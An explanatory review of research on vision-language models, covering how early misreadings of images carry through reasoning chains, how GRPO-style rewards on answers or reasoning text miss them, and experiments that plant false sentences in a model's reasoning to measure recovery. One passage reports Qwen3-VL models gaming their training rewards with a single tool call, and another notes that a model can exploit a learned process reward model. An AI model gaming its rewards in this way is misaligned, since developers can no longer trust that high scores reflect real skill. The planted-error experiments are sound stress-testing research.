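# How early misreadings carry through long reasoning chains, and why rewards on answers and reasoning text miss them

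## How a vision-language model reads, reasons and is rewarded

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes images and text as input and writes text as output. People use VLMs to answer questions about charts, transcribe scanned documents, solve geometry problems from diagrams and operate software from screenshots. Before answering, many current VLMs write a reasoning chain in which they describe the image, work through the problem and reach a conclusion.

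This passage can describe the image falsely or make a faulty inference. If the description is false and every inference after it is sound, the argument is coherent but wrong. Developers train reasoning largely by reinforcement learning, which scores a model's responses and makes high-scoring ones more likely. Most scores in use depend on the final answer or on the text of the reasoning, and a false description of the image need not lower either kind of score.

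### From pixels to tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words represented as long lists of numbers. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an introduction to the field, describes a common way to put an image into the same form. Software cuts the image into small squares called patches, and a neural network called the vision encoder turns them into lists of numbers that capture both local detail and the overall layout. A smaller network then converts the encoder's output into "visual tokens" of the size the language model expects. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same three parts, a vision encoder, a connecting network and a language model, in Qwen3-VL, a family of open-weight vision-language models from Alibaba. Its connecting network compresses each two-by-two block of visual features into a single token.

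According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 splits an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches, then averages them down to 256 visual tokens. Each token stands for a square of 56 by 56 pixels. On a bar chart whose axis runs from 0 to 60 over 600 pixels, bars of 40 and 45 differ by 50 pixels, slightly less than the side of one square. The difference can still be readable, because a token is a long list of numbers and can encode where an edge falls inside its square. But the language model works only from this summary of the image, which the encoder computed before the response began.

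### One token at a time

The visual tokens and the tokens of the question enter the language model together, and the model then writes its response one token at a time. *LRCP* (2026), a paper on reducing the number of visual tokens, gives the probability of a whole response $Y$ as

$$p(Y \mid F^v, F^t) = \prod_{j=1}^{L} p(y_j \mid F^v, F^t, Y_{1:j-1}),$$

where $F^v$ stands for the visual tokens, $F^t$ for the tokens of the question, $L$ for the length of the response, and $Y_{1:j-1}$ for everything the model wrote before position $j$. So each new token depends on the image, on the question and on the model's own earlier text. Nothing in the formula marks the earlier text as provisional. Once the model has written that a bar stands at 45, those words feed into every later prediction, much as they would if the user had typed them. In this sense an early statement becomes evidence for later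 ones.

Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026) observe in *On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training* that VLMs tend to put the visual information into words first and then reason over it. In their formulation, the model samples a description given the input, then samples its reasoning given both the input and the description. The image is still available in the second step, so the model could in principle correct a description that conflicts with it. How often it does so depends on how much the image still influences the later tokens.

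One way to estimate this is through attention, the weights a model gives to earlier tokens when it produces the next one. These weights add up to 1. Sammani and Deligiannis (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, tracked them in eight open-weight VLMs. Attention to the image peaked within the first few tens of generated tokens and then declined, while attention to the model's own text kept rising. *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern. Some of the decline is arithmetic. As *Look on Demand* (2026) points out, the number of visual tokens stays fixed while the text grows, so the image's share of total attention shrinks.

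Because attention weights are an imperfect guide to what a model uses, Sammani and Deligiannis also deleted all the visual tokens partway through the response. On LogicVista, a test of logical reasoning about images, the Qwen3-VL model with 8 billion parameters fell from 50.9% to 34.4% correct when the visual tokens were deleted after 50 generated tokens. Deleting them after 200 lowered its score only to 49.1%, but lowered the 32-billion-parameter version's score from 51.6% to 46.0%. Many responses had already ended by token 200, so the deletion did not affect them. The deletion also did not remove image information already held in the model's representations of its earlier text. Still, the experiment suggests that after the early part of a response, these models reason mostly from what they have already extracted from the image, so they may not check an early wrong number against the image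 later.

Research on text-only models suggests how an early error can affect later reasoning. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on questions that they often answered wrongly and then supported with false claims. ChatGPT could identify 67% of its own mistakes, and GPT-4 could identify 87%. The models could therefore recognize most of these claims as false, but had written them to fit an answer they had already given.

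Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured the effect in models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. A claim that followed a false claim was between 1.08 and 1.71 times as likely to be false as one that followed a true claim, and the ratio rose with model size. Larger models made false claims less often in both cases, but the rate fell more after true claims (from 0.74 to 0.29) than after false ones (from roughly 0.80 to roughly 0.50).

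A written error does not necessarily spread, at least in text. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested long chains of simple steps and found that models did better when they could see less of their own history, errors included. But models that reason before each answer did not show this effect, according to the summary of that work in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026).

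### Misreadings and reasoning errors

A *misreading*, or perception error, is a statement in the model's output that contradicts what the input shows. A *visual premise* is a statement about the image that later reasoning steps rely on. A *reasoning error* is a step that does not follow from the statements before it.

A bar chart shows sales of 40 in March and 50 in April, and a user asks by what percentage sales rose. The correct answer is 25%. The model writes that March stands at 45 and April at 50, subtracts to get 5, divides by 45 and answers 11%. The figure for March is a misreading, and it is also a visual premise because the calculation uses it. The response contains no reasoning error, because 11% would be right if March were 45. Another response might read both bars correctly but make a reasoning error, dividing the difference of 10 by April's 50 instead of March's 40 and answering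 20%.

Now the user asks which month was higher. The model again reads March as 45, compares it with 50 and correctly answers April.

A misreading is defined by the model's output, whatever the cause. The encoder may have blurred the top of the bar, or the language model may have written a number that is common in charts of this kind. Not every misreading affects the answer. If the model gets the colour of the bars wrong and never mentions colour again, the false statement is not a visual premise, and the answer can still be correct.

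### Training on checked answers

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) is the standard way to train reasoning on problems with known answers. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training an open language model, introduced the name. In RLVR, an automatic check of the answer replaces the learned model that scored responses in earlier methods. A response earns a fixed score, such as 1, if its answer passes the check and a lower one, such as 0, if it doesn't. This is an *answer-level reward* because it depends only on whether the final answer is correct. The method is appealing because a fixed check takes little compute and gives the model little to exploit.

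The most common algorithm in the experiments on VLMs is *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question the model writes a group of $G$ complete responses, called rollouts. Rollout $i$ earns the reward $r_i$, and the algorithm compares it with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

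The result $A_i$ is the rollout's *advantage*. Training makes the rollout's tokens more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. When the reward comes from the final answer, every token in the rollout has the same advantage, whether it is part of the chart description, the arithmetic or the answer.

Suppose a model writes eight rollouts for the percentage question. In two, it reads the chart correctly and answers 25%. In five, it misreads March as 45 and answers 11%. In one, it reads the chart correctly but divides by the wrong month and answers 20%. The two correct rollouts get a reward of 1 and the other six get 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. This gives the correct rollouts an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58. In the five rollouts with the misreading, training penalizes the false figure for March, as it should, but penalizes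 the correct arithmetic equally. In the rollout that divides by the wrong month, it also penalizes the correct reading.

Across the whole group, the advantages still favor the correct reading. The three rollouts with that reading have an average advantage of 0.96, while every rollout with the false one has −0.58. An answer-level reward can therefore teach reading on a question like this one, where hardly any rollouts reach 25% without the right numbers. But this depends on the arithmetic, because if every rollout with the correct figures had then got the division wrong, reading the chart correctly would have earned nothing. Wu and colleagues make this point in general terms, and in their measurements the reward follows correct reasoning more closely than correct perception.

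The training signal reverses when the question asks which month is higher. Suppose seven of the eight rollouts answer April, including the five that misread March as 45, and one mixes up the labels and answers March. The seven each get an advantage of 0.38 and the other gets −2.65, so training now makes the misreading more probable.

*Perception-R1* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example of this. A VLM working on a geometry problem referred to a right triangle that does not exist in the diagram but still gave the correct answer. An answer-level reward would have given that response full credit.

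The algorithm learns nothing from a group of rollouts that are all right or all wrong, because every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes. So if all eight rollouts misread March on the percentage question, all eight get zero reward and training doesn't correct the misreading. Developers often remove such questions in advance to save computation. The Qwen team, which trained Qwen3-VL with a different algorithm called SAPO, sampled 16 responses per question from an early version of its largest model and removed every image question that all 16 got wrong. That filter also removes any question on which misreading the image makes all 16 answers wrong.

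### Rewards that look beyond the answer

A *chain-level reward* scores the reasoning text as a whole, for instance its coherence, completeness or logic. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* describes one from the stage that taught the models to use image tools. Another VLM judged whether a response interpreted the tools' output correctly and reached its answer through "coherent, step-by-step reasoning". The models soon learned that a single tool call was enough to earn both this reward and the one for a correct answer, so the team had to add a third for making a suitable number of calls. The 11% response is perfectly coherent, so a judge of coherence would have little reason to mark it down.

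A *step-level reward* scores each reasoning step separately, usually with a *process reward model* (PRM), a model trained to do this. The approach developed in work on text-only math problems. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) built on 2022 work by Uesato and colleagues and collected 800,000 human labels on the steps of model-written solutions. Their PRM picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems in a subset of the MATH benchmark, well ahead of a reward model that learned from final answers. They used the PRM only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them.

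When a math problem is written entirely in text, a process reward model (PRM) receives the whole problem. With a chart, a PRM that receives only text cannot tell whether the value for March is 40 or 45, and one that also receives the image may misread it too. A PRM is also a learned judge, as *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) stresses, and a model in training can learn to exploit it.

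The step-level version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* computes a token's advantage by adding the normalized scores of its own step and all later steps. Tokens in an early misreading would therefore get credit for the sound arithmetic that follows, perhaps enough to outweigh a bad score for the misreading itself.

A *perception-level reward* scores whether the model's statements about the input are true, or whether they are sufficient to answer the question. Xiao and colleagues first list the facts about each image that matter for the problem. During training, a judge model checks which of these facts the response states correctly, and the reward is the fraction it gets right. If the list for the chart has two entries, March at 40 and April at 50, the response that answers 11% earns one half. A response loses reward for facts it omits or gets wrong, but not for extra facts it invents. In their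 tests on realistic images, Wu and colleagues instead asked a larger VLM whether the description was faithful to the image and sufficient for the question. A perception-level reward misses errors in the reasoning that follows. It gives full marks to the response that reads 40 and 50 and then divides by the wrong month, so both groups add it to the answer-level reward.

The table applies each reward to the three responses from the chart example, on the assumption that every scorer does its job without mistakes.

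| Reward | Misreads March as 45, answers 11% | Misreads March as 45, answers April | Reads 40 and 50, answers 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-level | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Chain-level, text only | High | High | Low |
| Step-level, text only | Every step passes | Every step passes | Division fails |
| Step-level, with the image | Reading fails | Reading fails | Division fails |
| Perception-level, share of two facts | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

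## A false sentence planted at the start of the reasoning

If a vision-language model reasons mostly from what it has already written, a misreading near the start of its response should often carry through to the answer. Researchers can test this by starting the model's reasoning with a false sentence about the image, letting the model continue, and checking whether its answer fits the sentence or the image. *Adoption* means the model answers in line with the false sentence, and *recovery* means it answers correctly despite that sentence.

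*Seeing Is Not Checking* (Lyu, Shi and Wang, 2026) ran this test on ten vision-language models. The models recovered only about half the time on questions about photographs that they could answer unaided. The experiment followed several years of work on *hallucination snowballing*, in which a model's false claim leads it to make further false claims that it would not otherwise make.

### Earlier work on snowballing

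The term comes from the 2023 study of ChatGPT and GPT-4 by Zhang and colleagues. In one example, GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime and supported this with the false claim that 13 × 745 = 9677. In a separate session, it recognized that 13 is not a factor. Telling the models to think step by step made wrong answers much rarer, but about 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained a snowballed claim. The researchers suggested training models on solutions in which a mistake is made, acknowledged and corrected.

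Zhong, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested the idea on images. They first had three models describe pictures, then asked about details the models had got wrong. On questions that the models answered correctly when asked alone, more than 59% of the answers now repeated the mistake. For a larger test, the team had ChatGPT write false descriptions for 4,973 questions and placed each description in the conversation before its question. When the prompt asked for a short answer, every open-source model lost at least 31 percentage points of accuracy. The 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 fell from 71% to 15%, and the 13-billion version did no better. GPT-4V fell only from 60% to 52%, and in some responses it corrected the false description.

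Longer conversations can make the damage worse. In *MM-Snowball*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built 4,992 six-turn dialogues and tested eleven models on 2,000 of them. In the third turn, the user asks a question that takes a false detail for granted. The user then refers back to that detail with a pronoun in the fourth turn, asks for an inference from it in the fifth, and tells the model to look closely at the image again in the sixth. Eight of the eleven models scored below 20% on the fifth turn. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 10.6% on the fifth turn and 74.4% on the sixth. The questions differ between turns, so the two scores are not directly comparable, but the model could evidently still use the image when told to. GPT-5 scored 49% on the fifth turn, and Kimi K2.5 and Seed-1.6 scored above 60%.

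Jiang and colleagues also tried seven fixes that need no training, including one of their own and one by Zhong and colleagues. The best raised Qwen2.5-VL's fifth-turn score from 3.15% to 3.5%.

Fan, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Recompute or Reuse?*, tested which part of a model's earlier reasoning misleads it when the image changes. After a model had reasoned correctly about one image, the researchers swapped in a similar image with a different answer, left the old reasoning in place and asked the model to reconsider. Across 16 VLMs, deleting the observations, numbers and deductions from the old reasoning produced 44 percentage points more answers that fit the new image than deleting equally long passages without evidence. Deleting the old final answer barely changed which answer the models preferred. So the models were mainly reusing the old premises rather than the old conclusion.

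Models could also carry those premises into new calculations. When a model had stuck to the old answer, the researchers asked it to apply a further operation to the same quantity. It gave the result implied by the old image 45 points more often with the old reasoning than without it.

### The experiment with 3,000 items

Lyu and colleagues left the image unchanged and varied only the first sentence of the reasoning. Their 3,000 items come in equal parts from three sources. The GQA items are questions about the colour, material or state of an object in a photograph. The ChartQA items are human-written questions about charts, and most of the questions need a calculation. The MATH items are competition problems, which the team turned into page images so that a model has to read every number and symbol from the image.

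Each item has a true sentence stating a fact the answer depends on. A false version changes one attribute, relation or number and implies a specific wrong answer. One chart question asks for the sum of a bar's values in 2019 and 2020. The true sentence gives the 2019 value as 0.29, and the correct sum is 0.46. The false sentence gives a different 2019 value, so correct addition gives 0.57. This is the same kind of error as reading March as 45 in the earlier example.

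The sentence goes at the start of the thinking block, the marked-off part of a response that holds the reasoning chain. Each model answered every question under four conditions: with no added sentence, with the true one, with the false one, and with a neutral one ("Let me carefully examine the image to answer the question."). The neutral condition shows whether adding a sentence there does harm by itself.

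The team then kept only the items that a model answered correctly both with no added sentence and with the true one. Let $C$ be this set for a given model, $a^+$ the correct answer, $a^-$ the answer that the false sentence implies, and $\hat{a}(x)$ the model's answer to item $x$ after the false sentence. The two rates are

$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{|\{x \in C : \hat{a}(x) = a^+\}|}{|C|}, \qquad \text{Adoption} = \frac{|\{x \in C : \hat{a}(x) = a^-\}|}{|C|}.$$

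They need not add up to 1, because a model can also give some other wrong answer or run out of space. The restriction to $C$ largely rules out failures caused by a model being unable to see the object or solve the problem.

The ten models are open-weight, come from seven families and have between 7 and 35 billion parameters. The table gives their average results. Its last column comes from a second version of the experiment, in which a text passage replaced the image.

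| Source | Correct after the neutral sentence | Adoption of the false sentence | Recovery, with the image | Recovery, with text instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (GQA) | 94.3% | 46.0% | 49.8% | 85.7% |
| Charts (ChartQA) | 96.0% | 19.8% | 69.1% | 78.7% |
| Printed mathematics (MATH) | 93.6% | 14.3% | 77.6% | 86.9% |

A neutral sentence did little harm, so the content of the false sentence caused most of the loss. Perception declines over a long response, but that cannot be the main cause here because the false sentence comes before any other reasoning.

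Uncertainty about the image doesn't explain the result either. On 500 of the GQA questions, the team recorded the probability each model assigned to its own unaided answer. Where that probability was at least 99%, average recovery was 47.5%, slightly lower than on all questions. This subset has as few as 25 questions for some models. But on the 544 GQA questions that all ten models answered correctly unaided, average recovery was still only 56.5%.

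Recovery rates differed greatly between models. Google's Gemma-4-26B recovered on 84% of the photograph questions and on nearly all of the others. Baidu's ERNIE-4.5-VL, which has about as many parameters, recovered on 16% of the photograph questions, 39% of the chart questions and 51% of the mathematics questions.

Lyu and colleagues suggest that recovery was higher on charts and mathematics because the false sentences there were less plausible. A changed number tends to give an odd result and clashes with what is printed, whereas a blue cap is as plausible as a black one. This explanation fits the averages, but the experiment did not vary plausibility separately. Within the charts, recovery was somewhat higher when the question asked directly for the value that had been changed (74.4%) than when that value was used in a longer calculation (67.7%).

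### The same evidence as text

Low recovery could mean that models trust their own earlier text regardless of the evidence against it. To test this, the team replaced each image with a passage containing the true fact: a description of the whole scene for photographs, the underlying data table for charts, and the original problem text for mathematics. The false sentence and the question stayed the same, and the comparison covered only items that a model could solve in both image and text form.

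On the photograph questions, average recovery rose from 50% with the photograph to 86% with a text description. Qwen3.5-9B went from 40% to 95%, and InternVL3.5-8B from 46% to 93%. In one item, the false sentence stated that a boy's hair was long. With the photograph, InternVL3.5-8B immediately answered "long". With the description, which included the words "short-haired", it corrected the error. On charts and mathematics, text raised recovery by only about 9 points on average, and the gain was statistically significant for five of the ten models in each case.

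Qwen3.6-35B was an exception. It recovered more often with the image than with text, on both photographs (59% against 52%) and charts (79% against 70%).

The photograph comparison favours text in one respect, because the researchers added a clause stating the relevant attribute to scene descriptions that did not mention it. In a sample of 500 items, they had done this for 110. The gap between text and image was 49 points on those items and still 30.5 points on the other 390. The models could extract the right fact from either source when nothing contradicted it, but they went back to the image less reliably after the reasoning had stated the fact wrongly.

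### Phrasing, placement and model size

Models were even less likely to recover when the false sentence began with "Looking at the image". This opening lowered Qwen3-VL-30B's recovery rate on the photograph questions from 62% to 43%, and Qwen3.6-35B's on printed mathematics from 85% to 43%. One problem was to solve $2^8 = 4^x$ for $x$, and the false sentence gave the exponent on the left as 10. Without the opening, MiMo-VL-7B read the equation from the page and correctly answered 4. With it, the model used the exponent 10 and answered 5. Natural misreadings often take the same form, so they may also be harder to recover from.

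Presenting the false sentence as a condition of the problem had mixed effects. On photographs, it lowered InternVL3.5-8B's recovery by 40 points and raised Kimi-VL-A3B's by 38.

The team also moved the false sentence from the reasoning to the user's message. Kimi-VL-A3B's recovery on photographs rose from 17% to 64% and ERNIE-4.5-VL's from 15% to 62%, while Gemma-4-26B's fell from 84% to 37%. The ten-model average rose only from 47% to 52% because these changes nearly cancelled out. A model may therefore resist a false sentence in its own reasoning but defer to one from a user, or the reverse. This makes the *MM-Snowball* dialogues harder to interpret, since their false detail enters through the user's question.

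Larger models recovered more often, but the improvement was uneven. Within the Qwen3.5 family, recovery on photographs was 14% at 2 billion parameters, 37% at both 4 and 9 billion, and 50% at 35 billion. The largest of these models uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for any one token, so the series does not cleanly isolate the effect of size. The contrast between Gemma-4-26B and ERNIE-4.5-VL suggests that training or design matters at least as much as size.

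### What adopting models attend to and write

The researchers tested whether models adopt the false sentence because it draws their attention away from the image. They replayed the responses in four models and measured attention to the image over the first 100 tokens after the sentence. In every combination of model and source, attention to the image in responses that adopted the false claim was at least 74% of that in responses that recovered. Nine of the twelve combinations showed no clear difference.

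For some photographs, they also knew where the object in question was. When MiMo-VL-7B adopted the false claim, its attention was 3.9 times as dense on that object as on the rest of the image, about the same as when it recovered. InternVL3.5-8B's attention was 1.5 times as dense on the object when it adopted the claim and 3.1 times as dense when it recovered. So attention to the object may help some models recover, but even strong attention did not prevent MiMo-VL-7B from adopting the claim.

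The team used the model's internal state at the end of the false sentence to estimate which of the two answers the model was leaning towards. In 19 of 20 measurements in InternVL3.5-8B and MiMo-VL-7B, this estimate did not separate the responses that would later recover from those that would not. Recovery seems to depend more on what the model does next.

Most models that adopted the false sentence carried on without noting a conflict with the image. Two AI annotators, Claude and Gemini, labelled a sample of 3,000 responses. Among the 740 that ended in the false answer, Claude found 18 that noted such a conflict and Gemini found 54. The two agreed poorly on this label, but both counts are low.

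Recovery was often silent too. By either annotator's count, more than half of the correct responses used the true fact without mentioning the false sentence, and only 21% to 26% explicitly corrected it. In about 14%, the thinking block built on the false claim but the final answer was still right. In one such case, the model committed to the false answer while thinking and re-examined the image only in the text after the thinking block, so someone reading the reasoning alone would have expected the wrong answer.

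### Three remedies

If models that adopt the false sentence already attend to the image, making them attend more should not help much. The team tried two ways of strengthening attention to the image during generation in InternVL3.5-8B and MiMo-VL-7B. With the plain false sentence, recovery changed by −2.7 to +4.7 points. A stronger variant, which also weakened attention to text, lowered recovery and left many more responses unfinished, with the number for MiMo-VL-7B rising from 73 to 356 out of 750.

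The second remedy was a cue directly after the planted sentence: "Let me check this condition against the image." It raised recovery on photographs for all ten models, by 2 to 15 points. On charts, it raised ERNIE-4.5-VL's recovery by 29.5 points and InternVL3.5-8B's by 25.4, but lowered Qwen3.6-35B's by 14.5. It also lowered GLM-4.1V-9B's recovery on mathematics by 13.5 points.

The cue also lowered accuracy when the planted sentence was true. On chart questions that Qwen3.6-35B had always answered correctly after the true sentence, its accuracy fell to 79.6% with the cue. In one case, the model checked the sentence against the chart, found it correct, and answered "True", even though the question asked for the difference between two values.

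Fine-tuning worked best. The researchers used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, to train InternVL3.5-8B and MiMo-VL-7B on examples that begin with a false sentence, check it against the image and reach the correct answer. They also trained a control version of each model on the same items with true opening sentences, to separate the effect of practice at recovery from the effect of extra training. The table gives recovery on items that neither version had trained on, averaged over all three sources.

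| Model and wording of the false sentence | Before training | Control training | Recovery training |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B, plain | 61.1% | 69.6% | 88.4% |
| InternVL3.5-8B, "Looking at the image" | 43.8% | 63.9% | 87.3% |
| MiMo-VL-7B, plain | 70.3% | 58.8% | 85.2% |
| MiMo-VL-7B, "Looking at the image" | 54.8% | 57.2% | 82.8% |

The training examples contained only the plain wording, so the models had learned something more general than a response to one phrase. Accuracy after a true sentence stayed above 93%, so the models did not learn to reject every opening claim. However, unfinished responses after the plain false sentence rose from 10 to 42 out of 750 for InternVL3.5-8B and from 48 to 96 for MiMo-VL-7B. The test items came from the same three sources as the training items and had a single false sentence in the same place, so the experiment does not show how well the skill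 transfers to errors in the middle of a response. The method resembles one that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2023, and reinforcement learning on planted errors aims to teach the same skill.

Fan and colleagues tested a more drastic intervention in their experiment with swapped images. They asked the question again and blocked the model from attending to its old reasoning while it answered. Across five Qwen models, answers that fit the new image rose from 35% to 54%, and answers that fit the old one fell from 39% to 4%. More than 40% of responses now gave neither answer, although the models had solved all these questions when they saw them fresh. A prompt without the block brought no reliable gain.

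### Wrong first steps in text

Text-only problems offer a comparison because they let the model check an early error against words. The results depend heavily on the kind of error researchers plant.

Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, studied two reasoning models on problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition. They stopped each model after its first step, defined as everything before the first "Alternatively", and had it give an answer. When this early answer was wrong, final accuracy after the full response was 40% lower on average. Hard problems make both wrong first steps and wrong final answers more likely, but the drop was still between 33% and 43% within groups of similar difficulty.

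They then planted errors directly. They took a correct solution the model had written, removed the sentences that stated the answer outright, and changed the remaining mentions of the answer by 1 or 10. The model then had to continue from this altered solution. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B answered correctly 94.8% of the time when it continued from the unaltered version and 28.5% when it continued from the altered one. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 71.4% to 37.0%. On a separate benchmark of flawed first steps, however, eight models lost at most 11.4% in accuracy.

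von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, found much better recovery. They interrupted nine reasoning models at five points in their own correct reasoning and inserted material such as a wrong step, a false mathematical fact or an unrelated paragraph from Wikipedia. Each model then continued eight times from the same point. For most models and insertions, the majority of continuations reached the right answer on nearly every problem. Early insertions did more harm than late ones, and the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, recovered least. Two of the largest kept more than 99% accuracy even after five wrong steps in succession.

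Differences in design probably explain much of the disagreement. Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that all their models could solve, and they inserted one bad step after at least some sound reasoning. Liao and colleagues used harder problems and planted an almost complete solution with a wrong result, which a model can refute only by redoing the work.

In text, models expressed doubt as they recovered from inserted errors. Normally, about 15% of the sentences in their reasoning expressed doubt about earlier steps. The share rose sharply after an inserted error and returned to normal within about five sentences. When von Recum and colleagues paraphrased the reasoning in a more assertive style without changing its content, the share fell to about 7%, and accuracy fell more consistently than after any inserted error. VLMs that adopted a false visual claim almost never expressed such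 doubt. Merely adding the word "Wait" after an inserted wrong fact raised recovery by at most about one point.

These planted errors are mostly faults in the reasoning, but models also misread text when no error has been planted. *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features* (2025) examined graph colouring, the task of colouring a set of points so that no two linked points match. All the reasoning models in the study, including o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1, sometimes invented links that were not in the prompt. A model that did so could reason validly and still conclude that a solvable problem had no solution. These invented links accounted for a significant share of every model's wrong answers, and for the vast majority of wrong answers from some models.

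### Planted errors and natural ones

A model may misread a bar on its own because its encoding of the image is unclear, and checking the image again could then produce the same wrong number. Lyu and colleagues exclude most such cases because they keep only questions that a model answers correctly unaided. Their recovery rates may therefore overstate how often models recover from natural misreadings. The rates could also understate it, because a model might word its own uncertain reading less firmly than the planted sentence is worded.

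Fan and colleagues studied natural errors by collecting wrong answers that four Qwen3-VL models had given on ordinary benchmark questions, with no swapped image, and letting each model try again. The models corrected 21% to 42% of their errors when they could see their wrong reasoning, and 46% to 61% when they could not. This is some evidence that a model's own mistakes also hinder correction, though the errors include faulty inferences as well as misreadings, so the figures do not isolate perception. The two versions trained to reason at length corrected the fewest errors when they could see their earlier reasoning.

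The other main limit is the size of the models tested. None of the ten models in *Seeing Is Not Checking* has more than 35 billion parameters, and those with more than 9 billion use only 3 or 4 billion for each token. The *MM-Snowball* tests included larger models. GPT-5 scored 19 points lower on the fifth turn than on the first, while Kimi K2.5 scored the same on both.

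## Stopping the reasoning early to see what longer reasoning costs

The experiments with planted sentences show the effect of a false statement once it is in the reasoning, but not whether longer reasoning makes a model more likely to write one itself. Comparing long responses with short ones would not settle this, because hard questions lead to both more text and more mistakes. In a sample of 100 questions in *Reinforcing Multimodal Reasoning via Token-Level Perception-Grounded Advantage Estimation* (2026), wrong reasoning chains averaged 547 tokens and correct ones 418. Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, avoided this problem by cutting off the same response at different points and making the model answer immediately.

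### Accuracy along the chain

They tested three open reasoning models, R1-OneVision, VLAA-Thinker and Vision-R1, each with 7 billion parameters, on four benchmarks. MathVerse and LogicVista mainly test reasoning, while MMStar and HallusionBench depend more on seeing fine or deceptive detail. They cut the reasoning off at commas, periods and line breaks, anywhere from the start (a direct answer) to the end of the full response.

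Accuracy rose early in the reasoning and then levelled off. On MMStar and HallusionBench, it later fell more than 2 points from its peak, cancelling most of the gain from reasoning. This happened in chains that were fairly short by current standards. Vision-R1's responses on those two benchmarks average about 240 to 250 tokens, or a paragraph or two of text.

GPT-5 then sorted Vision-R1's wrong answers by their main error. It attributed 55.23% to perception, such as misreading a chart, and 33.05% to faulty logic or arithmetic. Most of the rest were errors of knowledge. Vision-R1 gave the right answer to 32.35% of the perception errors when its reasoning was stopped at some earlier point. No earlier stop helped with the other two thirds, as one would expect if the model had misread the image from the start.

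The 32.35% is a generous figure, and Tian and colleagues call it a loose metric. A response contains many commas and periods, and each one gives the model another chance to hit the right answer, if only by luck on a multiple-choice question. With a single cut at a fixed place, the share of errors that an early stop repaired was much lower:

| Point of the cut, as a share of the response | Errors repaired |
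|---|---|
| 20% | 4.5% |
| 40% | 5.1% |
| 60% | 8.8% |
| 80% | 7.6% |
| All four combined | 15.4% |

Even these numbers count only the gains from stopping early, because they cover questions that the full response got wrong. Stopping early would also turn some right answers wrong. The accuracy curve includes both effects, so its drop of a little over 2 points is the better estimate of how much accuracy the last stretch of reasoning loses.

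### Showing the image again

Tian and colleagues attribute the late decline to *visual forgetting*, in which the model relies less and less on the image as its own text grows. In a randomly chosen MathVerse example, Vision-R1's attention to the image fell to almost nothing by the end. As noted earlier, some of that drop in attention is arithmetic, because the image's share shrinks as attention is spread over more text.

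To test the explanation, they inserted either a smaller copy of the image (*visual replay*) or a sentence such as "I have to look back" (*focus prompt*) at four evenly spaced points in the reasoning. Attention to the image jumped immediately in both cases, but accuracy rose only slightly. Averaged over four benchmarks, Vision-R1 went from 50.4% to 51.0% with the focus prompt and 51.7% with replay. VLAA-Thinker went from 49.1% to 49.7% with the focus prompt and 50.6% with replay.

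Replay may have done better than the focus prompt because it came in a new user message rather than in the model's own text, and not because it included a fresh copy of the image. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, found that this difference has a large effect. Like Fan and colleagues, they swapped the image after a model had reasoned about it, but they then added a sentence in which the model proposes to check the image again. Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking, the largest reasoning model they tested, then answered 34.1% of the questions correctly, compared with 88.8% without the old reasoning. When the user asked it to look again, it scored 85.4%, even with all the old reasoning still there.

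### VAPO

Replay requires extra computation on every question, so Tian and colleagues also built a training method, *vision-anchored policy optimization* (VAPO), which adds a reward for perception to GRPO.

1. Before training, GPT-5 writes 20 short claims about each image, ten true and ten false. One of the false claims, for a photograph of a bus on a flatbed trailer, reads "Many bus windows are shattered." GPT-5 sees the image but not the question.
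2. During training, the model writes five complete responses to each question.
3. The software picks 20 random points in each response, called anchors. At each anchor it takes the reasoning up to that point, appends one of the claims and has the model judge it, yes or no. The response itself stays as it was.
4. The judgements are combined into a perception reward, with more weight on later anchors.

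If $s_k$ is 1 when the model judges the claim at anchor $k$ correctly and 0 otherwise, $a_k$ is the anchor's position and $T$ the length of the response, then

$$R_{\text{perc}} = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}, \qquad w_k = e^{1.5\, a_k / T}.$$

A check at the very end counts about 4.5 times as much as one at the start. The total reward is

$$R = R_{\text{acc}} + R_{\text{fmt}} + 0.1 \cdot \mathbf{1}[R_{\text{acc}} = 1] \cdot R_{\text{perc}},$$

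where $R_{\text{acc}}$ rewards the right answer and $R_{\text{fmt}}$ the right format. Only responses with the right answer can earn the perception reward. Otherwise a model could collect it by barely reasoning at all.

Under plain GRPO, the model learns nothing from a group of responses that are all correct. VAPO still favours the responses in that group in which the model judged more claims correctly. If every response in a group misreads the chart and answers wrongly, none gets a perception reward, so VAPO does not help.

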